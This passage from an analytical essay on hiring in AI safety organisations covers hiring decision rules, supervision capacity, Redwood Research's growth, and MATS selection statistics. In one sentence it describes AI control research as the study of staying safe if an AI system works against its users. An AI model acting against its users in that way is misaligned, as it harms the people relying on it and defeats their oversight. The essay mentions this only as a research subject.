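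*C* also depends on when the employer is deciding. A member of 80,000 Hours who replied to comments on the post guessed that an employer has incurred about half the costs of a hire by the time it makes an offer, depending on whether there was a trial. The employer can't recover those costs by deciding not to hire, so *C* should exclude them at that stage but include them when the organisation is deciding whether to open a search. So a director might sensibly refuse to advertise a post and, in the same month, hire a former collaborator whose work the team already knows.

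To estimate *W*, an organisation has to consider the next candidate. Suppose another search would use up senior time and lose work worth two units in total, and would end with someone who has a 70% chance of success. With *B* at ten and *C* at 15, that person would be worth 2.5 units on average, so *W* is 0.5 after subtracting the two units for the search. The present candidate then needs at least a 62% chance of success. A candidate at 65% should get the offer, even though the next one would probably be slightly better.

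Some critics in the 2022 debate thought that MIRI could have improved its search cheaply. One proposed using a specialist recruitment firm, which they guessed would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per hire, and complained that MIRI's advertised route involved attending workshops and local meetings before even applying. A better search would raise *W* and justify a higher standard for the current candidate. But recruitment firms mainly find candidates, and GiveWell found that most of the work in recruiting was evaluating them. GiveWell's advisers and staff doubted that outsiders could do that well.

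Kokotajlo also suggested that a very small number of researchers produce most of the value and that some people are worse than useless, though his figures were only a rough guess. If he is right about the pattern, the best possible hire is extremely valuable, and the rule can favour hiring someone who will probably fail. If a success is valued at 100 and a failure at −15, the necessary chance of success falls to 13%. However, success here means hiring one of the exceptional researchers, and few candidates may have even a 13% chance of being one. A wide spread in ability can therefore justify both taking a chance on an unusual candidate and being as picky as Shlegeris was at MIRI.

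### A failure in a team of six

If one of the two senior researchers in a group of six spends a day a week fixing a new colleague's work, the group loses a tenth of its senior time. A firm of a thousand with 200 people able to supervise would lose a thousandth of its senior time to the same problem.

A wrong hire can also disrupt a larger share of a small team. If a quarrel makes each of the other five people 20% less productive, the group loses one researcher's output on top of whatever the new person fails to produce. In the large firm, a similar quarrel might slow five colleagues just as much, but the other 994 would be unaffected.

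A large employer can also rely on averages. If it hires 100 people, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it can expect about 60 successes and will rarely get fewer than 50. A small group that hires one person in a year, with the same odds, has a 40% chance that its only hire will fail. It probably has no other team that could use the person, and it may soon have to explain the year's results to one of the field's few funders.

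A good hire also makes a bigger difference to a small group, since one excellent researcher adds a sixth to the capacity of a team of six. If the benefit of a good hire and the harm from a bad one grew in the same proportion, the fraction in the rule would stay the same and small groups would have no special reason for caution. They do have a reason if bad hires affect their colleagues more than good ones do, or if one bad year could close the organisation. 80,000 Hours accepts that some aversion to risk can justify slow hiring even when the average value of a new hire is high.

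Small groups also limit how many people they take on at once, because each new hire needs training and changes how the others work together. 80,000 Hours describes this as a fixed number of hiring slots each year. Giving a slot to a doubtful candidate may leave no room for a better one later, and this risk raises *W* and with it the standard for hiring. The number of slots depends largely on how much time senior people have for supervision.

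### The argument for taking more risk

The opposing case comes from the 2026 study of 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to enter the field. These professionals averaged about 15 years of experience, in fields including technology, law, government, healthcare and communications. Most came forward through contacts made through the authors' first article.

That first article, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, drew on seven interviews and one written response from the employers' side. Its authors approached about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. They looked for recurring themes by labelling passages in the transcripts, grouping the labels and comparing the interviews. An AI system helped with the first round of labelling, and they then checked everything by hand. They used the same method for the second study.

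Seven of the people trying to enter the field described its hiring as conservative. Some had heard employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The interviewees contrasted this with the field's willingness to make risky grants. The study agrees that a wrong hire can do real harm, but it asks organisations to weigh the harm of an empty post just as carefully, particularly if they believe little time remains before very powerful AI arrives.

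Employers who ignore the cost of an empty post are in effect setting *W* too high. In the earlier example, a vacancy cost of two lowered the standard from 60% to 52%. A cost of five would lower it to 40%, and the organisation would then be right to hire many people it now rejects. Employers can easily acquire this bias because they rarely learn which of the candidates they rejected would have done well.

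One interviewee with experience of hiring at large technology companies said that in the best processes, the company immediately made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. This fits the rule, because an organisation whose standard already accounts for the value of further searching gains nothing on average by making a candidate who meets it wait while it looks for someone better.

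A reader who had worked in heavily regulated financial and professional services went further in a comment on the study, writing that employers there largely accept failed hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a post unfilled. The reader said these employers limit the damage by using a consistent hiring process and managing performance carefully afterwards.

The comparison suits some posts better than others. GiveWell found it much easier to hire for bookkeeping and simple web development, where it could define good work and find people who had already done something similar. A bank can usually do the same for an accountant. A small AI safety organisation might do it for an operations manager or an engineer hired to build a standard tool, but not as easily for someone who has to choose research questions.

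Careful performance management would still help, because the employer would find problems sooner and lose less on a failed hire. The first two rows of the table suggest that an employer can lower its hiring standard from 60% to 33% if it can reliably part with an unsuccessful researcher after five months instead of 15.

Part of that saving may come at the expense of the person who loses the job. At least three of the study's interviewees had left stable, well-paid posts while supporting families. GiveWell thought that an employer who persuades someone to quit a job or move house owes them a clear explanation, an attempt to solve the problem and enough notice to find other work. Redwood's critics reported dismissals with little warning and a high rate of burnout. They also knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work there because of its culture and lack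 of diversity. If quick dismissals put off good candidates, the employer's next search will be harder.

The interview study is weak evidence about researchers. Most interviewees were not technical researchers, and the first article says that too few technical organisations were interviewed. People who have struggled to get hired also have an obvious reason to think employers too cautious. The study did not measure the cost of the vacancies or follow anyone whom an employer had hired despite doubts. It makes a good case that organisations should estimate the cost of an empty post, but it cannot show that they would hire more researchers after doing so.

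Short timelines strengthen the case for quickly hiring people who can already work alone, but weaken the case for hiring people who need long training. If an organisation thinks it has three years in which its research can make a difference, a six-month vacancy wastes a sixth of that time, compared with a twentieth if it has ten years. But a newcomer who needs a year of guidance before becoming useful uses up a third of the three years.

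Redwood, a young organisation, grew quickly because its chief executive, Nate Thomas, worried that waiting for a very clear research plan before hiring would slow its learning and give fewer people the chance to contribute. In his reply to the critics, he called growing too quickly Redwood's most important error so far, and said that others had warned him about it several times. He thought the rapid growth had put inexperienced managers under strain and contributed to some staff having an unexpectedly bad time.

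## How many people the senior researchers can supervise

Redwood could afford to grow quickly, but it had few people with experience of managing research. Most small organisations eventually reach the limit of their supervision capacity, which is the number of less experienced people their senior researchers can guide before the guidance gets worse. An organisation at that limit can still hire someone who works independently, but anyone who needs help will leave less of it for their colleagues.

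### The argument from 23 interviews

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire and what stopped them. The interviewees worked at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders, and talked mainly about technical research. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up the results, which he described as a synthesis of impressions. He did not count how many people held each view.

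The argument is that few senior people can supervise others, and each can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, even when the organisation has money for more staff. If the seniors are fully occupied, the organisation can't train newcomers, so it hires only people who need very little supervision, in practice experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute straight away. A failed hire would use up senior time that nobody can replace, so employers also rely heavily on the word of trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Together, these practices keep promising juniors from being hired.

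Juniors who can't get research jobs don't gain the experience that would make them senior, so the field still has too few supervisors a few years later. MATS Research makes a related point when it urges the field to develop people who can eventually mentor others. A participant in an online discussion in about early 2023 was more direct, writing that beginners had plenty of short programmes to choose from, but few organisations could employ them afterwards because few people were senior enough to start one. The participant considered grants for independent research a poor substitute, since most people need to work with someone better than themselves.

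Another, more hopeful participant guessed that the best juniors could lead teams after a year or two of research. If that were true of many juniors, the large intakes of 2022 and 2023 should have eased the shortage of supervisors by the end of 2025. Employers were still complaining about the shortage then, though demand for them had probably grown too.

The exceptions were some larger, well-established organisations, which had people free to supervise but could not hire because internal rules limited their headcount. A fellowship might help them, since their researchers can mentor fellows who are not on staff, but adding senior researchers would not. Outsiders also have little chance of getting jobs building safety measures into AI companies' products, because the companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems.

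The argument is plausible, but the people making it have some reason to favour it. An employer would rather say that nobody has time to train juniors than admit to choosing badly among them. MATS Research, which runs a training programme, includes better training programmes among its proposed remedies. However, MIRI's recruiter said much the same in 2019, when he thought that more managers would have let MIRI hire engineers who did not suit its flat structure.

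A more direct test would be to see whether an organisation that gains a senior researcher starts accepting some applicants it would previously have rejected. It should do so if supervision was the limit. If it doesn't, the problem probably lies in its selection, its budget or the applicants themselves.

### A model of the senior staff

Let *S* be the number of senior researchers in an organisation, each supervising *k* juniors. Over some fixed period, say two years, a share *q* of the juniors become senior and a share *a* of the seniors leave. The organisation loses *aS* seniors and gains *qkS*, so the next number is

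*S*(1 − *a* + *kq*).

The senior staff grows when *kq* is larger than *a*, that is, when each senior trains more replacements than the organisation loses.

Suppose an organisation has three seniors, of whom 30% leave in each period. If each supervises two juniors and a quarter of the juniors become senior, the organisation ends the period with 3(1 − 0.3 + 0.5) = 3.6 seniors on average. If each supervises four juniors instead, the juniors get less attention and only a tenth of them become senior. The organisation then ends the period with 3(1 − 0.3 + 0.4) = 3.3 seniors on average, because it has trained fewer supervisors despite paying for twice as many juniors.

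The table shows the other cases, assuming *q* falls by the same amount with each extra junior. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Juniors per senior (*k*) | Juniors in total | Share who become senior (*q*) | Seniors after one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.325 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.175 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

On these numbers, three juniors per senior is slightly better than two, and with five the senior staff shrinks. These differences compound, so if nothing else changed, an organisation with two juniors per senior would have about 7.5 seniors after five periods, compared with about 4.8 for one with four.

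An organisation that hires no juniors has to find about one new senior per period from outside just to stay the same size. Hiring that person from another safety group adds nobody to the field. A senior who leaves to start a new group is lost to the old employer but can still train people. Both Anthropic and Redwood had founders who came from earlier AI organisations. The right value of *a* therefore depends on whether one is counting seniors in a single organisation or in the whole field.

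The model also counts only future supervisors, not research output. Twelve poorly supervised juniors might produce more research this year than six well-supervised ones, and an organisation that expects very powerful AI within three years might reasonably prefer that. It would have fewer senior staff later, but it would need them only if its forecast turned out to be wrong.

A group this small can lose seniors over a period even when the average number of seniors is rising. If the organisation has two juniors per senior, and each departure or promotion is independent of the others, it has about a one in five chance of ending the period with fewer seniors than it had at the start.

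To use the model, an organisation would have to decide who counts as senior. It could count someone as senior if they have chosen a project, brought it to a sound result and guided at least one other person through another project, without a more senior colleague having to rescue either project. The organisation would then need to record who left and where they went, how many juniors each senior supervised, and how many of those juniors met the definition two years later.

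The organisation could learn little from its own records. If one of six juniors becomes senior, the probability of that result is about 35% whether the true share is 10% or 25%. Several organisations would have to pool their records. Even then, a low *q* among seniors with many juniors could mean that they gave each one too little time, or that their organisation had lowered its standards to fill so many places. Following the same supervisors through busy and quiet years would help to separate these explanations.

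### Redwood Research and its critics

Redwood's anonymous critics of 2023 thought it had too few senior machine learning researchers when it grew. Its leaders put more of the blame on their own unclear plans and inexperienced management.

*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. Redwood began its first large project in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months. It managed the first doubling by January 2022 and had about 20 people by the middle of that year, many of them interns or part-timers. Buck Shlegeris, who had moved to Redwood from MIRI, now calls the plan foolish. Redwood had expected to quickly become better than other groups at managing large amounts of safety research.

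If two or three of those 20 people could guide research, each had about six to nine others to supervise. The following winter Redwood also brought in 30 to 50 juniors for a short programme on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. According to the critics, many of the programme's projects had too little mentoring and failed in predictable ways. Shlegeris was losing confidence in interpretability at the time, and remembers walking around the empty classroom during a week's break, wondering whether the work made sense.

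The critics mainly cited the staff's limited experience. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics thought comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had much more experience, advised Redwood only part-time. Redwood recruited almost entirely from the effective altruism movement, where it found many able juniors but few senior machine learning researchers. The critics thought it would attract more senior researchers if it wrote up its work for the wider research community.

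The critics blamed the lack of senior researchers for at least two disruptive changes of direction. In its first large project, Redwood tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. The model still failed on randomly chosen stories. The critics said Redwood should have taken almost a decade of failed attempts at similar problems as a warning.

Several people defended Redwood's staff. One commenter thought a doctorate was only a fair proxy for skill and would generally rate four years at a leading AI company more highly, but also wanted Redwood to give more weight to machine learning experience when hiring. Steinhardt thought Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, though weaker than them at experiments. Steinhardt advised Redwood, so he knew its work but was not neutral.

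Steinhardt also objected that the critics' method would make any ambitious research look bad in its early years. People had told him that some of his own most successful projects would fail. Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, added that the team had read the earlier work and consulted experts before starting. He acknowledged that Redwood had made serious mistakes in the project, but denied that ignorance of the field was one of them. If he is right, a more experienced team might have chosen the same problem, though it might also have given up sooner.

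Another commenter asked how Redwood could follow advice to hire senior researchers when the whole field was short of them. A reply pointed out that funders and job applicants could still act on the criticism. Redwood could also have acted on it by hiring fewer juniors.

The critics were anonymous, and *against anonymous hit pieces* objects to this on the principle that people should be able to face their accusers. It also warns that anonymous attacks on an organisation's research or culture are easy to abuse. Readers could not weigh the critics' motives, which matters most for the claims about culture. The claims about size and experience were easier to check, and Thomas accepted that Redwood had grown too fast.

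He traced the fast growth to Redwood's lack of clarity about what kind of research it wanted to produce. Shlegeris draws a similar lesson, that an organisation should work out what it wants to do and be good at before it hires a lot of people. In one later project, staff joined while the leaders were still confused about the underlying ideas, and the staff's productivity was disappointing. More supervisors would have helped only if they had also cleared up the confusion.

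Redwood had serious talks with Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah and came close to hiring them, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris believes that either would have made a larger staff work much better, and that Perez would have pushed for quicker, smaller projects. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez had less experience in 2022 than he has now and would have needed strong views about what Redwood should change. Neither can know, but even Shlegeris's more hopeful view depends on one or two particular people, not on senior researchers in general.

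Redwood shrank through 2023. It had four full-time staff when it wrote its first paper on AI control, the study of how to stay safe even if an AI system is working against its users. For a time only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left, partly because they were thinking of closing Redwood and joining AI companies. They then rebuilt it around control research, and by about August 2025 it had 12 full-time staff, plus interns and MATS fellows. It was still publishing research in May 2026, including Greenblatt's analysis of how much full automation would speed up AI development.

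Redwood recovered with twelve staff, two of them leaders. That left five others per leader, not counting interns and fellows. This is not far below the 2022 ratio, so the recovery does not show that Redwood needed fewer people per leader. By 2025, though, the leaders knew what they wanted to study, and some of the staff were supervising fellows themselves.

Some of those people had learned on the job. Shlegeris says that many of the researchers on one control project had little experience when they began and later did productive work at Redwood. Greenblatt first came to Redwood in late 2021 to help write and teach a training course, and by about 2023 he was influencing decisions about the organisation's size. In 2023 a staff member at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, said that Redwood's courses and its former staff and applicants were the group's largest source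 of recruits. The former staff count as losses to Redwood in the model, even though they stayed in the field.

### Research managers

An organisation can also free up senior researchers' time by giving some of their supervisory work to a research manager, who knows enough to follow the research but does not have to come up with the ideas. The manager can meet each junior regularly, agree the next steps, chase missing data or computing time, comment on drafts and notice when someone is stuck or unhappy. The senior researcher still has to judge whether the question is worth asking and whether to believe the result.

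Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision and each junior needs five. The senior can take two juniors. If a manager provides two of the five hours, the senior spends only three hours on each junior and can take about 3.3. Three seniors could then supervise ten juniors instead of six, and the manager would need about 20 hours a week. If a quarter of the juniors still became senior, the organisation in the model would end the period with 4.6 seniors instead of 3.6.

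At that rate, one full-time manager would allow an organisation twice the size to take on about eight more juniors. MATS's 2024 study suggested a similar figure of five to ten, though neither figure is based on records of how managers spend their time.

A manager's help is only a partial remedy because juniors may learn research taste mainly from their time with the senior researcher. If the manager replaces too much of that time, fewer juniors will learn to choose their next project, even though more will finish their current one on time. A manager with too little technical knowledge could also keep a flawed experiment going for months without noticing the flaw.

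Good research managers may also be hard to find, because demand for them was already growing when MATS Research held its interviews. In 2026, people who run AI safety training programmes complained that ambitious juniors with a talent for management often went into research fellowships instead, because those offered a clearer career path. An organisation might find a manager more easily among experienced project leaders in other technical fields, since a manager would need to know less about alignment than a senior researcher.

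### What AI agents change

The 2025 interviewees said AI had already changed the work of junior and senior staff in different ways. Some teams at AI companies reported that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that could build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did, because they noticed when code was poorly designed and told the agent what to correct. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced, and somebody later had to rewrite the tangled code.

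Agents can therefore give supervisors more work even while saving juniors a great deal. Suppose a senior researcher can check ten results a week, and two juniors produce five each. If agents raise each junior's output to 15, the senior can check only a third of the results, and the juniors may be no better than before at telling which ones need checking. The researcher who described an agent-based workflow in mid-2026 spent more time reviewing agents' work than on any other task, and had no juniors' results to check.

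The interviewees expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable. In reply to a reader, MATS Research added that AI companies were already looking for fast experimenters with exceptional taste, or for people who could also come up with research directions.

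It is hard to say how far to trust these forecasts. The same reader had asked how well employers' predictions from 2024 had held up. MATS Research had not checked them systematically, but its impression was that the three types of researcher were still useful, though the emphasis was shifting.

If the forecasts are right, agents could make the shortage of seniors worse. A senior who once needed two juniors to run experiments may now prefer to direct agents, because they don't need salaries or career advice. If the organisation in the model cut its juniors from two per senior to one for every two seniors, and a quarter of them still became senior, it would have about 2.5 seniors at the end of the period instead of 3.6. It might do more research during the period, and each senior might find the work easier, so its staff would have little reason to object. The loss would matter less if agents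 learned to choose experiments and judge the results, because the organisation would then need fewer seniors.

Agents could also help to train juniors. They can answer routine questions and catch simple errors, which might reduce the time each junior needs from a senior researcher. Juniors who can run an experiment in a day instead of a fortnight also get more practice at deciding what to try next. That practice will improve their judgement only if somebody points out the bad decisions, but a senior could now comment on ten decisions in an hour instead of one.

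MATS Research did not measure the quality of the code or the time seniors spent on it, and agents have improved since the interviews. A group of organisations could test the claim by giving senior and junior researchers the same experiments and the same agents. They would record how much help each person asked for and have someone else check the results without knowing who produced them. If the juniors' results held up about as often as the seniors', employers could require less experience. Otherwise, the errors would show what the juniors still had to learn.

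## Screening applications: what tests and records predict

A small organisation that receives several hundred applications for one post has to reject most of them based on a form, a CV or a short test. Even an accurate screen lets through many unsuitable applicants when suitable ones are rare.

### Two screens and 400 applicants

Suppose 20 of 400 applicants could do the job. A first screen passes 80% of these 20 and 10% of the other 380. A second screen is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first's.

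| Stage | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| After the first screen | 16 | 38 | 30% |
| After the second screen | 12.8 | 3.8 | 77% |

After one screen, fewer than a third of the remaining candidates could do the job. After two, about 13 suitable people and four unsuitable ones remain, but the organisation has lost more than a third of the suitable applicants. A third screen of the same quality would raise the suitable share to 96% but leave only ten suitable people. An organisation with one post can usually accept such losses, but they are a bigger problem for a fellowship with a hundred places, or for an employer looking for one exceptional person, who may be among those rejected.

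In practice, two screens often misjudge the same people. Someone who writes and talks well may do well in both an essay and an interview without being able to do research, while someone with poor English may do badly in both. An interviewer who has seen the first score may also just confirm it. Suppose that, for reasons like these, a third of the 38 unsuitable people pass the second screen, leaving the organisation with 13 unsuitable candidates and 14 suitable ones. It would gain more from a second screen that tested something the first one missed.

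### What selection research has measured

Psychologists judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. Employers long relied on estimates from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues reanalysed the existing reviews in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) and arrived at lower figures.

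| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job. If scores have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, the higher scorer of two random candidates will be the better performer about 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure is 56%, which is not much better than chance.

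The two sets of estimates differ mainly because of range restriction. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, whose test scores are usually more alike than those of all applicants, and this weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Earlier reviewers adjusted their figures upwards to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argued that this adjustment was far too large, because many of the studies had tested existing staff, whom employers had mostly chosen on other grounds. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that existing staff can also have much more similar scores than applicants, and that leaving out the adjustment makes the estimates too low. In both sets of estimates, structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

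The screens in the example of 400 applicants are much better than any of these methods. Suppose the 20 suitable people are the 5% of applicants who would perform best, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A test would need a correlation of about 0.8 with performance to keep 16 of the 20 while passing only 54 people. A test with a correlation of 0.4 would keep about eight of the 20 if it passed the same number of people.

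These figures apply only roughly to research. Most of the underlying studies covered ordinary jobs in which supervisors rated the staff. A researcher's results arrive later and depend heavily on the problem and the mentor, which probably makes them harder to predict. Applicants for research posts have also often completed demanding degrees, so an ability test may distinguish between them less well than between applicants for a typical job.

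The advantage of structure probably does carry over, because it comes from comparing candidates on the same questions. Two researchers could ask every candidate to find the flaws in the same experiment, and mark the answers separately before discussing them. At an hour per candidate, 54 candidates would take 108 hours of researchers' time, so a small organisation would have to narrow the list first. Work samples are harder to adapt, because a test of a few hours can include debugging or planning an experiment, but not deciding to drop a project after two months. An employer is more likely to see that kind of decision in a longer work trial.

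### Where the MATS figures come from

The most detailed evidence from within AI safety is a set of 31 short analyses of selection at MATS, compiled on 10 May 2026. They are unsigned and on a separate website from MATS's own, and MATS does not appear to have vouched for them publicly. They almost certainly come from MATS or someone working for it, because whoever produced them had anonymised records from five cohorts, mentors' private ratings and plans for the next intake. An AI agent probably did much of the work, since the notes to one analysis, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mention a project memory and a file whose name refers to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

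Outside sources confirm parts of the process but none of the statistics. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow accepted in the following round describes similar stages, with essays, references, a coding test, a test of research taste and separate applications to mentors. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes the joint team of mentors from the two companies that also appears in the analysis.

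The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables. About 600 people reached the last stage of the summer 2026 selection according to the text, but MATS's table lists 804. People whom MATS let through by special routes may account for part of the gap. Application records explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings according to the text, but 34% for one cohort and 26% for another according to the table. The tables are safer to rely on because they are closer to the data, but all the figures are provisional until MATS confirms them.

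### What predicted selection in summer 2026

Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first check by a language model. A language model then graded their materials, and MATS used the grades to choose most of the 804 who could apply to individual mentors. The mentors shortlisted 189 people, two thirds of whom received offers.

For experimental research, MATS combined the grades into a composite score, weighting research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Technical execution was itself weighted 50% for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the mentors' work.

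MATS measured how well the composite score predicted mentors' choices by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shortlisted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Among everyone who applied for experimental research, it was 0.82, but this overstates how well the score predicted mentors' choices, because MATS had used the score to decide which applicants the mentors would see. Among the applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68.

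The composite was better at finding weak applicants than at choosing among strong ones. Mentors shortlisted about 1% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, but only 29% of the highest-scoring fifth.

MATS had set the composite weights by judgement. Its paper *Are the composite weights right?* fitted new weights to mentors' choices among 480 applicants, 65 of whom they had shortlisted.

| Grade | MATS's weight | Fitted weight |
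|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The fitted weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, but some gain was inevitable because the analyst tested the weights on the same people used to fit them. Giving all five grades equal weight worked as well as MATS's own choice, so a small organisation probably need not spend long choosing exact weights. The zero weight for machine learning engineering is surprising, but it may partly reflect who reached this stage, since people whom MATS let through mainly for their engineering would tend to be weaker in the other areas that mentors cared about.

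Mentors also wanted different skills. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that interpretability mentors put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while AI control and oversight mentors looked for software engineering and soft skills. Using one score for all mentors was a compromise that a small organisation with a single research programme doesn't have to make.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of only 0.53 for the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed, a count that treats a substantial project the same as a short course. A question that asked applicants to rank AI risks, scored against a reference ranking, did better, with an AUC of 0.65. Mentors shortlisted 15% of the fifth who agreed most closely with the reference and 4% of the fifth who agreed least. But this question rewards agreement with the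 programme's view, so a well-informed applicant who disagrees would score badly.

The research-taste test is a more direct attempt to measure what employers say they lack. Applicants evaluated a fictional research direction, and those in the following round proposed hypotheses and decided which to pursue first. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test had an AUC of 0.63 among the 393 people who took it, almost the same as the composite. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test seems to measure something different, as a second screen should. But in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.095.

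MATS's rejections were not always final. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, mentors shortlisted 15% of the 567 people who had applied to an earlier cohort, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had probably improved and others may have been good enough the first time, but the records don't separate the two groups.

Applying also takes a lot of time, and some of the difficulties have little to do with research. The fellow from the following round spent 35 to 40 hours on the application, including 20 to 25 on essays for nine teams of mentors, eight of which said no. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by another MATS fellow who applied to several fellowships, describes monitoring software that cancelled a timed test without explanation. Its writer could still apply only because of a separate screen recording. Programmes also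 set deadlines on the same weekend, which favours people with free time over those with full-time jobs. A practice session and two weekends' notice would remove some of these difficulties with little effort.

### The coding test

Until summer 2026, MATS used a standard programming test from CodeSignal, a testing company. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of their fellows.

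| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

MATS's overview recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, because the scores helped to predict admission but not ratings. Even the link with admission is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because reviewers probably saw the scores when deciding whom to admit. MATS also recorded suspected cheats' scores as zero, which would have raised the AUC for admission when reviewers rejected them.

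The low correlations with mentors' ratings do not show that the test is useless, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. Let *x* be an applicant's test score and *y* their later performance, both scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one among all applicants. If their correlation is *ρ*, then

*y* = *ρx* + *e*,

where *e* is everything the test misses and has a variance of 1 − *ρ*². Admitting people by test score reduces the variance of *x* to some smaller value *v* but leaves *e* unchanged. Among those admitted, the covariance of *x* and *y* is *ρv* and the variance of *y* is *ρ*²*v* + 1 − *ρ*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

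*r* = *ρ*√*v* / √(*ρ*²*v* + 1 − *ρ*²).

If scores follow a bell curve and only the top 5% get in, *v* is about 0.14. A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants then becomes

(0.4 × 0.37) / √(0.02 + 0.84) ≈ 0.16.

With 70 fellows, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.12. If the true correlation among fellows were 0.16, the observed one would usually fall between −0.08 and 0.38, so a single cohort is too small to distinguish a fairly good test from a useless one.

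Across three cohorts, the average correlation, weighted by cohort size, is −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.05. That interval excludes 0.16, so it would be evidence against a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants if MATS had simply admitted the top scorers.

MATS reviewers weighed the test against other evidence. The programme admitted 8% to 13% of the people who took the test, and an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 means many of those admitted had ordinary scores. Applicants with low scores needed some other strength to get in, while very good programmers could get in with less other evidence in their favour. As a result, the link between test scores and performance becomes weaker or even negative among those admitted.

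To see how much weaker, suppose reviewers form an overall judgement of each applicant and admit the top tenth. Among those admitted, the covariance between test and performance is

*r*(test, performance) − 0.83 × *r*(test, judgement) × *r*(judgement, performance),

where each *r* is a correlation among all applicants. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.5 with the judgement, which would produce an AUC of about 0.77, and the judgement has a correlation of 0.6 with performance. The amount subtracted is then 0.25. A test with a correlation of 0.25 among all applicants would show none among fellows, and one with 0.4 would show about 0.2.

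On these assumptions, the top of the interval for the three cohorts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 among all applicants. That is close to the figure Sackett and colleagues give for tests of mental ability, so the test could still help to sort a large pool. But reviewers seem to have given it slightly too much weight. If they had given it the right weight, the expected correlation among fellows would be about 0.07, just above the top of the interval.

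Mentors' separate ratings support this explanation. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher test scores tended to receive lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. It's more likely that reviewers admitted some strong programmers despite doubts about their commitment than that programming skill makes people care less about AI safety.

A small natural experiment in the summer 2026 round also supports the test. MATS let 14 people through to the mentors because of their coding scores, although their composite scores were too low. Mentors shortlisted five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had qualified normally. A difference this large would be unlikely if mentors found the two groups equally attractive. Being shortlisted does not show that the five went on to do good research, and mentors may have known about their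 coding scores.

The same problem of inference came up earlier at a student discussion programme about effective altruism. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that interview scores had no clear relation to how involved participants later became. One commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height has little correlation with pay because every player is already tall. The programme's organisers replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. That is a fair answer, but their samples were so small that the 95% interval for the correlation in one round ran from −0.67 to 0.66.

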